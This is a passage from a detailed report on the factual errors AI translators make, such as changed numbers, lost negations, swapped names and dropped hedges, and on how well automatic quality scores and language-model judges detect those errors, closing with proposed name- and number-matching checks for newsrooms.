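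Tang and colleagues attribute these errors to the design of language models, which learn patterns in text and are poor at exact calculation. Current flagship models are much better at arithmetic than the ones in this test, so they probably make fewer of these errors. Some mistakes didn't involve units. One model changed "five out of six" unsafe signals to six out of five, and another changed a fourth place to a bronze medal.

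Punctuation can change a number too. In German, 123.456 means 123,456, but an English reader would take it as a little over 123. Kaye (2026), in *Analysis of Numerical Localisation in LLM Translations*, tested five small models on 700 English and German sentences from parliamentary debates, medical documents and news commentary. The best model, Qwen3-4B, scored 92% on numbers translated into German and 88% on those translated into English, but only 64% on dates translated into English. A translation earned one point for the right value and one for the right format, so many of the lost points may be for formatting rather than wrong facts. The scoring also accepted dates in British or American order, so it could miss 3 July becoming 7 March.

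Changing units causes larger errors. Thellmann and colleagues found that DeepL, a widely used translation service, had changed feet and cubic feet to metres and cubic metres in the Slovenian version of a maths problem, which made the calculation wrong. If the numbers stay the same, that change makes a length 3.3 times too long and a volume 35 times too large.

### Negation

Even small models seldom lose a "not" in translation, an error that would reverse the sentence's meaning. In *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026) had six open models translate 216 sentences in English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese. Each sentence had a positive and a negative version, such as "Schneider did not testify via videolink". GPT-5.6 judged whether the main clause stayed positive or negative, as in the original. It did so at least 97% of the time for every model when translating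 from English, and at least 93% when translating into English.

Those figures are upper limits on the error rate, since unclear and untranslated clauses counted as failures. At the 7% limit, an article with three negative sentences would have a 20% chance of losing or garbling at least one. However, the tested sentences were easier than many in the news because they used only the plainest form of negation. They left out words such as "never" and verbs such as "believe", where the position of "not" can be ambiguous.

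Nguyen and colleagues also compared a model's internal activity on positive and negative sentences, and found a pattern that could add or remove "not" when they applied it during translation. A pattern taken from English sentences also worked on the other languages. Random disturbances of the same size never caused the models to add a negation, but caused them to drop up to 8% of the existing ones. This suggests that an AI translator is more likely to drop a "not" than to invent one.

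Dropping a prefix can also reverse a word's meaning. In *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?*, Mohammed, Naszadi and Niculae (2026) had AI agents play Diplomacy, a strategy game in which players negotiate, while software translated messages between two language groups. In 46 messages the software turned "disarmament" into "armament". Games with more of these errors tended to have more clashes over territory, although the correlation was modest (0.34).

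### Who said or did what

In the Pali study, the three stronger models misidentified who did something, or to whom it was done, in at least one translation in 425. Among their major errors, only mistranslated religious terms were more common. In one verse, the daughters of Māra, a demon who tempts the Buddha, promise their father that they will tie up the Buddha and bring him under Māra's power. One translation had them tie up their father instead, ending with "you will be under our control", and nothing in the English suggests a mistake.

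Some languages make this error easier because writers can leave out a subject or object that is clear from context. Writers do this constantly in classical Chinese and often in modern Chinese and Japanese. For *Do Evaluation Metrics Detect Errors in Classical Chinese to English Translations?* (Quinjica, Bennett and colleagues, 2026), three experts examined several language models' translations of 150 difficult passages. Recurring errors included missing subjects and objects, swapped pronouns and wrong titles. The team illustrated these errors by altering good translations, for example changing "He might occupy the place of a prince" to "I might", and a duke to a king. In an interview, a similar error would attribute an official's opinion to the reporter.

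AI translators sometimes switch a person's gender partway through a text, so that one person seems to be two. Mohammed and colleagues had four small open models translate 360 short English texts into Arabic, Russian and Romanian. Each text was about a single person, such as an architect and "her career trajectory". Native speakers then counted the people in each translation. Depending on the model and language, they found exactly one person in 69% to 89% of the texts. In most of the failures there seemed to be two, because the software had switched between masculine and feminine words. These languages mark gender on many words that are neutral in English, so the software has to pick the same gender each time. The texts contained little else that could go wrong, but in a news story the same error could make a minister's statement look like someone else's.

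### Certainty

French newspapers mark unconfirmed reports with a verb form. "Le ministre aurait démissionné" means "The minister has reportedly resigned". An AI translator that writes "The minister has resigned" turns a rumour into a fact, in fluent English. The German verb *sollen* can cause a similar error. "Er soll Geld genommen haben" means "He is said to have taken money", but translated literally it becomes "He should have taken money". Both examples are constructed. These errors probably happen because English has no verb form with this meaning, so the translator has to recognise the usage and add a word such as "reportedly".

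No one seems to have published a count of how often AI translators change "may" to "will" or drop "reportedly". Annotators using MQM would normally label such a change a mistranslation, a category that includes many other errors. The closest example in the research is a French exam question in which DeepL translated "Wrong", a moral judgement, as "Faux", which means factually false. Researchers could measure the rate by writing pairs of sentences that differ only in certainty, as Nguyen and colleagues did for negation.

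### Omitted clauses

*HalOmi* (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2023) sorts omissions by size. A word-level omission leaves out one or two words, a partial omission leaves out at least three, and a full omission leaves out all or nearly all of the sentence. The scale measures how much text is missing, not how much the loss matters, so a missing "not" or "reportedly" would fall into the mildest class.

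One of their examples is an English sentence about how Germans after the war "aren't trusted to have" many submarines. The Arabic translation dropped "trusted to", so in Arabic the Germans simply cannot obtain many. A reader would have no reason to suspect that the original was about other countries' distrust.

Omission rates vary widely between models. Grok 4.3 left out important text in at least 2.8% of the Pali passages, while the other three models together did so in about 0.08%. Asking a model to translate more text at once can also cause omissions, as it did in the DelTA experiments.

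### Added content

HalOmi uses the same three sizes for hallucinations. Its annotators marked a word as a hallucination, rather than a bad translation, if they found no word in the source that could plausibly have led to it. For example, one source sentence was about an ice hockey player who had two goals and two assists in Washington's win over the Atlanta Thrashers. In the Chinese translation, he received two awards at a match in Atlanta, "but he did not receive any award". The annotators marked the last clause as a partial hallucination.

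The team studied a small version of NLLB-200 in 18 translation directions. In every direction, at least 3% of the translations contained a hallucination and at least 17% an omission. These rates don't represent everyday use, because the team deliberately included many translations that automatic checks had flagged as suspicious.

A year earlier, in *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022) had searched about 1.3 million German-to-English translations by their own neural translator. Automatic detectors selected 3,415 of them, in which professional translators found 294 hallucinations. Earlier research had put the natural rate of hallucinations between 0.2% and 2%, and they expected theirs to be near the low end. In one case, a complaint that bus and subway tickets were too expensive, especially in Stockholm, became a description of a hotel in the centre of Stockholm,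 close to the train station. As in Guerreiro's later study of multilingual models, they did not count wrong names as hallucinations.

*Challenging Multilingual LLMs*, a paper from Alibaba and Tianjin University, found that leading current models have hallucination rates at or near zero on older tests. The paper counts only four kinds of failure as hallucination, so a changed number or a lost "not" would not be included. Small factual changes therefore make up a larger share of the remaining errors, while invented details such as hotels have become rare.

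### HalloMTBench and its 33% rate

Because the older tests had become too easy, the Alibaba team built HalloMTBench in October 2025. It divides hallucinations into two classes, each with two types:

| Class | Type | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction detachment: the model does not follow the request to translate | Untranslated text | A message in English comes back reworded in English |
| Instruction detachment | Wrong language | Japanese requested, Chinese produced |
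| Source detachment: the content does not come from the source | Added content | "I got a Sky Q Mini Box" becomes "I bought" one on Tmall, a Chinese shopping site |
| Source detachment | Repetition | One Chinese character repeats without end |

Of the four types of hallucination, only added content is likely to go unnoticed, since readers can see the other three. Added content made up 69% of the hallucinations from Qwen3-Max, while output in the wrong language made up 69% of those from GPT-4o-mini.

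The team built the test in four stages:

1. Four leading models translated about 4 million English sentences into 11 languages, for a total of about 16 million translations.
2. Three other models judged each translation, and the team kept those that at least two of the three called a hallucination.
3. Five professional linguists checked these and assigned each to one of the types.
4. Senior annotators reviewed a tenth of each day's work and settled disagreements.

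This left 5,435 verified hallucinations. The team then had 17 models translate the 5,435 source texts. GPT-4o-mini had the lowest hallucination rate, 33.2%, and most of the others were below 58%. Seed-X-PPO-7B, a small ByteDance model trained for translation, had a much higher rate of 84%.

These percentages aren't rates for ordinary translation, because the test included only texts that a leading model had already failed on. The 5,435 hallucinations came from about 16 million translations, or roughly one in 3,000. The judges may have missed some, but even a rate several times higher would be far below 33%. The comparison between models is not quite fair either, since four of the 17 were translating some sentences they had already got wrong.

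Slator's trade press article *Alibaba Flags Hallucination Risks in Multilingual AI Translation* left out this distinction. It gave the rates as "33% to nearly 60%" and reported that top models still "hallucinate frequently when translating between languages". It mentioned that the team had designed the benchmark as a stress test, but not that every item was a known failure. A reader would reasonably conclude that a good model invents something in a third of its translations. The article also described source detachment as "adding or omitting content", although HalloMTBench does not test for omissions.

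### Specialised translators and large language models

Specialised translators and general language models make somewhat different factual errors. The table shows the share of numbers that four systems translated correctly from Chinese into English in the test by Tang and colleagues. NLLB-200 is a neural translator, Tower-7B is a language model with extra training in translation, and the other two are general language models.

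| Type of number | NLLB-200 | Tower-7B | Llama 3.1 70B | GLM-4-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large units | 90.8% | 94.9% | 82.7% | 98.9% |
| Ranges | 73.6% | 94.6% | 91.2% | 97.6% |
| Negative numbers | 73.1% | 100% | 92.6% | 100% |
| Decimals | 99.6% | 98.8% | 98.4% | 100% |
| Average of all ten types | 88.6% | 95.4% | 92.6% | 96.2% |

The neural translator converted large units better than Llama, a far bigger model, but got more than a quarter of the ranges and negative numbers wrong. The test had only 41 negative numbers, so the error rate for those is rough. In Kaye's test of English and German, both general models did better than the three translation models with almost every kind of number, date and time. The models' age may explain that result as much as their training, because the best general model was also one of the newest.

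Some errors are specific to language models. They can produce the wrong language, answer a question instead of translating it, or interpret too freely, as with the bronze medal. In the Diplomacy games, 2,142 messages began with an unneeded phrase such as "Sure, here is the translation", though readers can at least see this kind of error.

Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026) compared stronger systems in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*. Seven AI systems and a human had translated 497 passages, 94 of them from news, from English into Russian for WMT in 2024, and professional translators marked the errors. A system from Dubformer, a dubbing company, had the fewest penalty points per passage (8.2), followed by Claude 3.5 (9.3) and the human translator (9.4). Tower-70B, a language model trained for translation, had 11.0. In the translators' separate ratings of overall quality,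 Tower-70B and Yandex's specialised system came out slightly ahead of GPT-4, while Llama 3 70B came last. Specialisation alone therefore did not decide the ranking. The best AI systems may have been more accurate than the human, though less fluent.

The experts also marked far more errors than the official WMT annotators, with 4.66 per passage, including 1.74 major ones, compared with 0.65 and 0.22. Experts spent a median of 6.3 minutes on each translation of a passage, compared with 34 seconds in the official campaign. In-house evaluators who used the official method but took more time found 3.34 errors per passage. The WMT error rates for ordinary news may therefore be too low, at least where annotators worked as quickly as the official ones did here.

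### Text length and less-resourced languages

In the large collection behind HalloMTBench, hallucinations were most common in source texts of fewer than 50 characters, at about 0.24%. The rate was lowest between 100 and 499 characters and rose again for longer texts. Very short texts, such as photo captions and short headlines, give the model little context, while long texts give it more to keep track of.

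The number of hallucinations also varies by language, even among widely used ones. The team translated the same number of English sentences into each of the 11 languages and found 1,025 hallucinations in Portuguese but 51 in Chinese. Models often wrote Spanish when asked for Portuguese, and Chinese when asked for Japanese, presumably because those pairs share much of their vocabulary or script.

In HalOmi, hallucinations were more common when one of the languages was Kashmiri, Manipuri or Yoruba, which have little training data, than in pairs such as German and English. For these three languages, translating from English produced more hallucinations than translating into it, while the better-resourced languages showed the reverse. Part of that difference may be due to the texts, because the English sources included untidy online comments and the Kashmiri, Manipuri and Yoruba sources did not.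 A newsroom that translates Yoruba articles into English might therefore see fewer hallucinations than one that translates English articles into Yoruba. However, HalOmi tested only one small model from 2022, and no comparable dataset covers the current leading models.

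## Do automatic quality scores notice a wrong name?

Automatic scores change little when a name is wrong, sometimes no more than when the spacing changes harmlessly. Large language models that mark individual errors do better. In one test of English-to-Russian translation, a combination of three models marked 82% of the serious errors that professional translators had found, while xCOMET marked 34%. The test did not count names separately.

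### How a trained scoring model works

Older scores such as BLEU and chrF count the words or characters that a translation shares with a human reference. COMET and MetricX instead predict how a person would rate the translation. Both use a neural network trained first on text in about a hundred languages, then on translations that people have rated. Quinjica and colleagues note that most of those ratings come from WMT and cover news translated between modern languages.

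The original COMET, from 2020, scores a translation in four steps:

1. The network turns every token of the source, the translation and the reference into a list of numbers that depends on the words around it.
2. The software averages these lists within each text. This leaves one list for the source (*s*), one for the translation (*h*) and one for the reference (*r*).
3. It joins the lists for the translation and the reference to several comparisons:

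$$x = [\,h;\; r;\; h \odot s;\; h \odot r;\; |h - s|;\; |h - r|\,]$$

4. A small network converts *x* into a score.

The symbol ⊙ multiplies two lists number by number, and the vertical bars give the size of each difference. Large differences suggest that two texts mean different things. In training, the developers adjust the network to make the average squared gap between its score ŷ and the human score *y* as small as possible:

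$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat{y}_i - y_i)^2$$

Nothing in this formula refers to names, numbers or negation. The network picks up whatever helps it predict the rater's number.

A reference-free model does the same job with only the source and the translation. COMETKiwi processes the two together, so the network can compare their words directly. MetricX uses a different multilingual network and predicts an MQM-style penalty. One version, MetricX-QE, leaves out the reference. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (2025) describes the newer models Google entered in WMT's 2025 evaluation contest, but most of the tests below used the 2024 version.

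xCOMET predicts a score and also labels the tokens that it treats as part of an error, with a severity for each. A marked stretch of words is an error span. It works with or without a reference.

Large language models can rate a translation or list its errors without special training. GEMBA, for example, is a set of prompts that instruct a GPT model to do one or the other.

### Why one wrong name moves the score so little

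The invented Polish sentence about the port loan has 22 words in English. Replacing the European Investment Bank with the European Central Bank changes one of them. If the list of numbers for that word changes from *v* to *v′*, and the lists for the other words stay the same, the average for the sentence changes by only

$$\bar{h}' - \bar{h} = \frac{v' - v}{22}$$

In practice the lists for the other words change a little too, because each depends on its context. Newer models such as COMETKiwi don't average this way, so averaging can't be the whole explanation.

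A bigger problem is probably that *v* and *v′* are similar to begin with. The network learned its lists by filling gaps in ordinary text, so words that fit the same gaps end up with similar lists. "Investment" and "Central" both fit between "European" and "Bank" in a story about money. This similarity usefully keeps the score from falling much when a translator chooses a good synonym, but it can also keep the score high when the translator names the wrong institution.

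The training ratings don't help much either. Name errors made up between 1.4% and 16.5% of the errors in machine translations in the three WMT campaigns that labelled them. The scoring model receives only a number for each segment, so it doesn't learn which word the rater objected to.

Raters also miss errors. *Beyond Prompts* (Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues, 2026) compared WMT's annotators with professional linguists on the same English-to-Russian translations. The annotators had marked only 27% of the serious errors that the linguists found. Training on ratings like these teaches a model to give high scores to many sentences with wrong facts.

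Catching some errors takes knowledge that a scoring model may lack. In a story about a Taiwanese politician, for example, recognizing that the Chinese surname 謝 should be "Hsieh" and not "Xie" requires information about who he is. If the translator lacked that information, the scoring model, which is usually much smaller, probably lacks it too.

In the SemEval contest on difficult names, when the University of Alberta team gave GPT-4o the correct names, the share of names it got right rose by 41 percentage points and its COMET score rose by 3.1. If the corrected names caused the whole rise in COMET, each added roughly 7.5 points out of 100 to its translation's score. The test used questions of fewer than 25 words, so a wrong name in a long news paragraph probably lowers the score by less. A correct translation with unusual wording could easily lose as many points as one with a wrong name.

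### REBEAL: swapped names in the reference

Kim and colleagues built their REBEAL test to find out what happens to a score when the human reference is wrong. They started with human-corrected translations from English into German, Chinese and Korean, with 705 segments per language from social media, literature, news and speech. Then they made altered copies, each with one of seven faults:

- typos
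- fragments left in English
- a translation into the wrong language
- a neighbouring sentence in place of the right one
- an extra sentence
- a reversed negation
- swapped names

The program spaCy located the names of people, places and organisations, and GPT-5.5 suggested a different name of the same type for each. If a name appeared twice, each occurrence got a different replacement. Many segments contain no names, so this version of the test has 425 segments in German, 366 in Korean and 347 in Chinese. To check all seven faults, two native speakers of each language compared 300 pairs of clean and altered references. They preferred the clean one 99.8% of the time and called the rest ties.

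The team then scored the same machine translation twice, once against the clean reference and once against the altered one. Their main measure is the violation rate, the share of segments in which the altered reference produces the higher score:

$$\nu = \frac{\text{number of segments with } M(h_i, \tilde{r}_i) > M(h_i, r_i)}{N}$$

*M* is the score, *h<sub>i</sub>* the machine translation of segment *i*, *r<sub>i</sub>* the clean reference, *r̃<sub>i</sub>* the altered reference and *N* the number of segments. In one of the paper's examples, "Vicente Siso's painting is exhibited" becomes "Pablo Picasso's painting is exhibited". A translation that correctly names Siso produces a violation if it scores 0.90 against the clean reference and 0.91 against the altered one.

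| Score | What it measures | Violation rate, swapped names | Average over all seven faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| chrF | Shared characters | 98% | 15% |
| BERTScore | Similar word representations | 95% | 15% |
| UniTE | Predicted human rating | 65% | 12% |
| xCOMET-XXL | Predicted human rating | 27% | 8% |
| MetricX-24-XXL | Predicted human rating | 23% | 7% |

Three of the eight scores Kim and colleagues used, COMETKiwi and the reference-free versions of UniTE and MetricX, serve only as a fixed baseline. They don't use the reference, so altering it can't change them.

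Names were the worst category for every score in the table. xCOMET and MetricX did better in German (19% and 12%) than in Korean (26% and 27%) or Chinese (35% and 30%).

xCOMET and MetricX also did worst on the segments with the fewest names. Kim and colleagues divided the segments into thirds by number of names. The violation rate was 38% for xCOMET and 30% for MetricX in the third with the fewest names, and 9% and 12% in the third with the most. The result for segments with few names matters more, because most human references with a name error contain only one such error.

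A score that ignored names would still shift slightly when the reference changed, going up about as often as down, so its violation rate would be near 50%. xCOMET therefore had some sensitivity to names where its violation rate was 27%, but little where it was 38%.

The average size of the score change is also informative. xCOMET runs from 0 to 1, and Kim and colleagues reversed the MetricX scale so that a lower score is worse on both metrics.

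| Fault in the reference | Average fall in xCOMET | Average fall in MetricX |
|---|---|---|
| Typos | 0.326 | 8.10 |
| Reversed negation | 0.073 | 1.16 |
| Swapped names | 0.060 | 1.18 |

Reversing a negation and swapping names each changed the MetricX score by about 1 point, which is the MQM penalty for a minor error. The typos affected between 30% and 90% of each reference, which partly explains their much larger effect.

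### How swapped names changed the ranking of systems

Kim and colleagues also ranked nine translation systems with each score, first with clean references and then with altered ones. Nine systems form 36 pairs. If *D* pairs change order, the agreement between the two rankings is

$$\tau = 1 - \frac{2D}{36}$$

which is 1 when nothing changes. With swapped names, chrF reversed 6 to 8 of the 36 pairs, depending on the language. xCOMET reversed 2 or 3 and MetricX 1 to 3. Five of the other six faults reversed at most 2 pairs for any score. The exception was a reference in the wrong language, which disturbed xCOMET and MetricX about as much as swapped names did.

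A newsroom that compares several translation services by their scores on a few hundred articles could rank them in the wrong order if the scores are close and the human references contain wrong names.

Combining scores did not solve the problem. Averaging xCOMET with its reference-free counterpart changes nothing, because the reference-free score is the same both times. Taking the lower of the two cut xCOMET's violation rate from 38% to 21%, but only by discarding the reference-based score in most segments. Kim and colleagues also treated a large gap between the two scores as a warning that the reference was faulty. This worked fairly well for untranslated fragments, but did no better than guessing for swapped names.

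### Problems with the REBEAL figures

On average, chrF rose by 43 points out of 100 when the references had swapped names. Names alone can't easily explain this, because chrF counts shared characters, and replacing a name that matches the translation should lower the score. Something else in the altered references must have made them much more similar to the machine translations.

In the example in the paper's appendix, the English source says that a device runs for about four hours on a full charge and contains no name. The altered German version begins with the surname Weber and also rewords the rest of the sentence. If many of the altered references differ like this, xCOMET and MetricX would have added points for the closer wording and subtracted points for the name. The 27% and 23% would then overstate how often a wrong name alone earns a better score, and the small average falls might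 hide a larger penalty for the name.

Even a clean experiment would be hard to interpret, because the machine translation stayed the same throughout. Suppose the translation correctly names Siso and the reference wrongly names Picasso. A good score should hardly change, because it should be based on the source, but a poor score that doesn't depend on which painter is named would hardly change either.

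A smaller part of the study uses errors from human translations instead of artificial ones. WMT's 2024 data include two human translations of the same English texts into German. Kim and colleagues took 288 segments in which one translation had no marked error and scored it against the other, which was flawed in 215 of them. For those 215, chrF had a slightly negative correlation with human ratings (−0.16, compared with 0.14 when the reference was also clean). MetricX's correlation hardly changed (0.24 compared with 0.26). This supports the view that trained scores cope better with faulty references, but the test covers errors of every kind, not only wrong names.

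The biggest limitation for news is that the test puts the wrong name in the reference, whereas a newly translated article has no reference and any wrong name is in the translation. REBEAL therefore doesn't measure whether COMETKiwi or MetricX-QE would react to "European Central Bank" in the English version of the Polish story. Measuring that requires a test that alters the translation.

### Early tests that altered the translation

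In 2022, Chantal Amrhein and Rico Sennrich concluded that COMET, an automatic quality score, was not sensitive enough to wrong numbers and names. They generated many candidate translations of each sentence between English and German, used COMET to score each candidate against the others, and kept the highest-scoring one. Errors that often survived this selection were ones that COMET did not penalize enough. Additional training on artificial errors did not fully remove the weakness.

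Their method resembles the common practice of choosing among candidate translations by automatic score, as PseudoRef, the WMT entry described earlier, does. If the score can't distinguish two names, a candidate with the wrong name can win because the rest of its sentence is more fluent. The same thing can happen in training. When Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to raise its COMET score, its accuracy on names fell slightly.

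Later that year, *ACES* (Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou, 2022) introduced a much larger test, with 36,476 examples in 146 language pairs. Each example has a source sentence, a reference translation, a good translation and a worse one with a particular kind of error. A score passes if it ranks the good translation higher. Without the reference, the same example can test a reference-free score.

ACES covers 68 kinds of accuracy error. Some are simple deletions, as when the worse translation of a sentence about cruises drops the words "to interesting cities on the Danube" but is still fluent. Others deliberately use a reference that doesn't help identify the better translation. In one example, a German source asks what *Brühe* means, and the English reference asks what "stock" means. The candidates are "vegetable stock" and "penny stock", and only the German word shows which is right.

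The researchers recommended that developers combine scores with different strengths and give the source text more weight. Four years later, Kim and colleagues reached a similar conclusion and proposed training scores specifically to check that names in the translation match those in the source.

They base their argument that this would work on an experiment in which they asked the language model Qwen3.5-27B to translate each segment while showing it a faulty reference. Six of the seven faults changed its translations by 23 to 25 points on a measure of how many edits separate two texts, but swapped names changed them by only 1.4 points. So a language model can apparently rely on the source when a reference has the wrong name. But Qwen is a different network from the ones inside xCOMET and MetricX, and Amrhein and Sennrich's experience suggests that extra training would help but not solve the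 problem.

### A duke who becomes a king

In 2026, Quinjica and colleagues used an approach similar to that of ACES for translations from classical Chinese into English. GPT-4o-mini translated passages from a digital library of pre-modern texts. The researchers then introduced one error at a time into the translations and measured how far each score fell. Two specialists checked the results, which left 1,031 pairs with errors and 334 with harmless changes. The specialists agreed on 67% of the pairs they checked, so the data contain some noise.

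One kind of error changed a person's title, for example by turning the duke of Zhao into a king. This is similar to an entity substitution in news, since it credits an action to someone with a different office. Every score in the study could distinguish a real translation from an unrelated one or one with its words shuffled, but none reliably detected changed titles.

The scores use different scales, so the team expressed each fall in standard deviations from that score's average fall. Zero means an average fall and a negative number means a smaller one. A below-average fall can still be a fall, so Quinjica and colleagues go too far in treating negative numbers as failures to penalise the error. It is safer to compare an error with a harmless change scored in the same way. The table shows three scores that don't use a reference.

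| Change to the translation | xCOMET-QE | MetricX-24-QE | GEMBA (GPT rating) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "He" becomes "I" | +0.06 | +1.06 | +0.53 |
| "Crow" becomes "pigeon" | +0.56 | +0.21 | +0.80 |
| The subject of a sentence disappears | +0.32 | +0.50 | −0.15 |
| A title changes, such as duke to king | −0.09 | −0.12 | −0.20 |
| Harmless: a name loses a space | −0.15 | −0.17 | −0.65 |
| Harmless: new sentence breaks or small rewording | −0.11 | −0.56 | −0.78 |

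A changed title affected xCOMET-QE scores about as much as either harmless change did, and MetricX-QE scores about as much as removing a space from a name did. The differences in effect are smaller than the uncertainty in the figures. An editor who looked only at these scores couldn't tell a translation with the wrong rank from one with an unusual spelling.

In the pronoun row, replacing "he" with "I" also changes only one word, but the MetricX-QE score fell sharply, so the length of the error isn't what matters. Dukes and kings are both rulers, and the two words fit the same sentences, which supports the explanation that the networks represent them almost identically. The names of two banks or two ministries would probably be as hard to tell apart.

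GEMBA did somewhat better. Its ratings fell less for title errors than for most other errors, but clearly more than for the harmless changes. This suggests that a large language model has some sensitivity to titles that the smaller trained models lack.

News could be easier than this test, because the trained scores learned mostly from news and not at all from classical Chinese. It could also be harder, because political stories usually have more names than classical passages. DEMETR, the 2022 test by Karpinska and colleagues that inspired this one, used modern texts and replaced names with others of the same category, but it predates xCOMET and MetricX-24.

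Mohammed and colleagues found a related gap in a reference-free version of COMET. The models it scored highest, EuroLLM and Aya Expanse, still often made one person look like two. One version of Gemma 3 referred to people consistently but scored slightly lower.

### How well marked errors match those of experts

A model that marks error spans should in principle be more useful to an editor than a score, because it points to a word that someone can check. Researchers test these models by comparing their marks with those of human experts. They use two measures. Recall is the share of the expert's errors that the model also marked, and precision is the share of the model's marks that match an expert's. F1 combines them:

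$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The English-to-Russian test by Popov and colleagues has the strongest human baseline. It reuses the detailed annotation scheme that some of the same researchers designed for the earlier English-to-Russian study. Three professional linguists independently marked errors in 600 translations, chosen to cover a wide range of systems and quality. Two linguists' marks served as the standard, and the third's showed how closely a person could match it. A mark counted as a match if it shared at least one character with a mark in the standard.

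| Who or what marked the errors | Precision | Recall | F1 | Recall, serious errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third expert | 44.3% | 46.8% | 45.5 | 65.3% |
| WMT's annotators | 61.9% | 12.3% | 20.6 | 26.6% |
| xCOMET-XXL | 36.4% | 18.3% | 24.3 | 33.5% |
| GPT-5.4 with the GEMBA error prompt | 43.0% | 24.6% | 31.3 | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.4 with the team's prompt and examples | 46.2% | 51.5% | 48.7 | 74.7% |
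| Three language models combined | 45.8% | 60.3% | 52.1 | 82.0% |

xCOMET missed two-thirds of the serious errors. When it graded an error as serious itself, an expert had marked a serious error in the same place only 37% of the time. A newsroom that relied on it would therefore miss most of the serious mistakes and still spend much of its checking time on false alarms.

The combination of three language models found more of the serious errors than the third expert did, at about one-twentieth of the cost of expert annotation. This means that current language models can match trained linguists at this task, at least from English into Russian. It doesn't mean that the combination is better than an expert, since an expert gets no credit for marking something the other two experts overlooked.

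Much of the gain came from the instructions. Without worked translations in its prompt, GPT-5.2 had an F1 of 31.2 when given full definitions of each error type, and 39.3 when also given short examples of each. Adding worked translations annotated by WMT's raters lowered F1 to 37.0, while adding ones that several experts had annotated together raised it. So the gaps in ordinary ratings can affect a language model through its prompt, just as they can affect a trained model through its training data.

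### Other comparisons with human annotators

Thellmann and colleagues ran a smaller test on exam questions that DeepL had translated from English. One professional annotator for each of nine languages marked the errors in 25 segments. GPT-5.2 had an average F1 of 0.55, and the reference-free version of xCOMET had 0.28. Three other large language models scored lower than xCOMET, with Mistral-Large at 0.23, GPT-4o-mini at 0.15 and Llama 4 at 0.13. With only one annotator per language, the test could not measure how closely annotators would agree.

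They also adapted ACES so that each human translation had one known error in a known place, and tested three of the language models on it. Across 20 languages, Mistral-Large marked exactly the right words for 42% of the accuracy errors. Its recall rose to 71% when the team allowed up to three extra tokens on each side. The 71% figure is the relevant one for an editor, because a mark that covers a whole phrase still leads to the wrong word in it.

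Almaghout and colleagues measured how often human annotators agree with each other and how often four language models agree with the humans. On mistranslations, the category that normally includes wrong names, the models matched a human annotator about as well as another human did in the 2023 data (F1 of 0.32 to 0.37, compared with 0.37). They were worse at omissions, with an F1 of 0.06 to 0.30, compared with 0.36 between humans. In the 2025 data, the F1 for major errors was 0.21 or 0.22 between models and humans, compared with 0.32 between humans. The study did not test the strongest models available, and it gave the models no worked examples.

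The models also had trouble stating where an error was. At least 80% of the character positions they gave did not match the words they quoted, so Almaghout and colleagues had to search the translation for the quoted words instead. A newsroom tool that highlights errors would need to do the same, or it would highlight the wrong words.

The results of WMT's 2025 contest for automatic evaluation look much worse. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) describe accurate error detection as a persistent challenge in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*. According to Almaghout and colleagues, the best systems reached an F1 of 9% to 13%, compared with 47% for humans. The contest counted matching characters, so a system scored lower if it marked a whole phrase when the human marked one word.

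These F1 figures can't be compared across studies, because Popov and colleagues count an overlap of one character as a match, while Thellmann and colleagues require an overlap of at least 80% of the shorter mark. Perrella, Morales Agostinho and Zaragoza (2026), in *Span-Level Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*, point out that there is no established way to measure how well a model detects errors. Comparisons within a study are safer, and in both the Popov and Thellmann studies the best language models were well ahead of xCOMET.

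None of the comparisons reports how often a model marks a wrong person or institution. Most marked errors are of other kinds, so a model could have a high F1 and still miss wrong names. The 82% for serious errors is encouraging, but these also include garbled sentences that any reader would notice.

Some newsrooms can't send an unpublished article to an outside company's model, but they may be able to run an open one themselves. *CompactQE* (Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues) shows that open language models with fewer than 30 billion parameters can produce a score, a list of errors and a corrected translation from one prompt. Their scores agree well with human judgements of which translation system is better overall. Those judgements are averaged over many segments, so one wrong name hardly affects them, and the agreement is weak evidence that a model would catch a wrong name in a particular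 article.

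## Which checks can find a wrong name or fact?

Software can check a translated sentence without a human reference translation by comparing it with the source, a database or another translation. It can also use the translator's own probabilities or ask a language model to look for errors. Researchers have tested these last two methods in some detail. There is less evidence on the simpler comparisons, so the case for them is based mostly on how they work and on tests of their parts.

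Any check can be judged by its precision, the share of its alarms that are right, and its recall, the share of the errors that it finds.

### Matching names through a database

This check needs the source article and the translation:

1. The software finds the names in each text.
2. It looks each one up in a database such as Wikidata, which gives an entry the same identifier in every language.
3. It compares the two lists of identifiers and flags any that appear on only one side.

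In the invented Polish story about a port loan, *Europejski Bank Inwestycyjny* links to the entry for the European Investment Bank. If the English version names the European Central Bank, the two banks' identifiers differ. The alarm can show the English names of both entries, so the editor doesn't need to read Polish.

The lookup is the weak step. The search in the KG-MT system ranked the right entry first for 85.9% of its test questions. If the software had to find the right entry once in each language, and its mistakes were independent, it would get both right 74% of the time. An article with 12 names would then produce about three false alarms. Names in the news are mostly easier than the ones in that test, so the actual number of false alarms should be lower.

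A press officer like Marta Keller probably has no entry, but the software can instead compare the spelling of her name in the original and the translation. In the Mizo court judgments, this check would have flagged all 28 of the 842 names that the AI translator corrupted or dropped, including a few harmless changes. It only works when both languages share an alphabet. Between Chinese and English, the software would have to accept Xie, Hsieh and Tse for the surname 謝, so it would miss a wrong choice among them.

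When a city's name stands for an institution, the check can flag correct translations as well as wrong ones. If "Brussels" means the European Commission, for example, the check would flag "the Belgian government", which is wrong, but also "the European Commission". A newsroom could reduce these false alarms with a list of the bodies that each capital's name can stand for.

### Comparing numbers and dates

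Software can check numbers and dates by converting every figure in both texts to a plain value, putting dates into one format, and flagging any value that appears in only one text. For example, the Chinese 3.5亿 becomes 350,000,000, and the German 123.456 becomes 123,456. This check would catch €40 million becoming €400 million. It would also catch two examples in Specia's guidelines, a meeting that moves from 8am to 8pm and a drive of 20 kilometres that becomes 20 miles.

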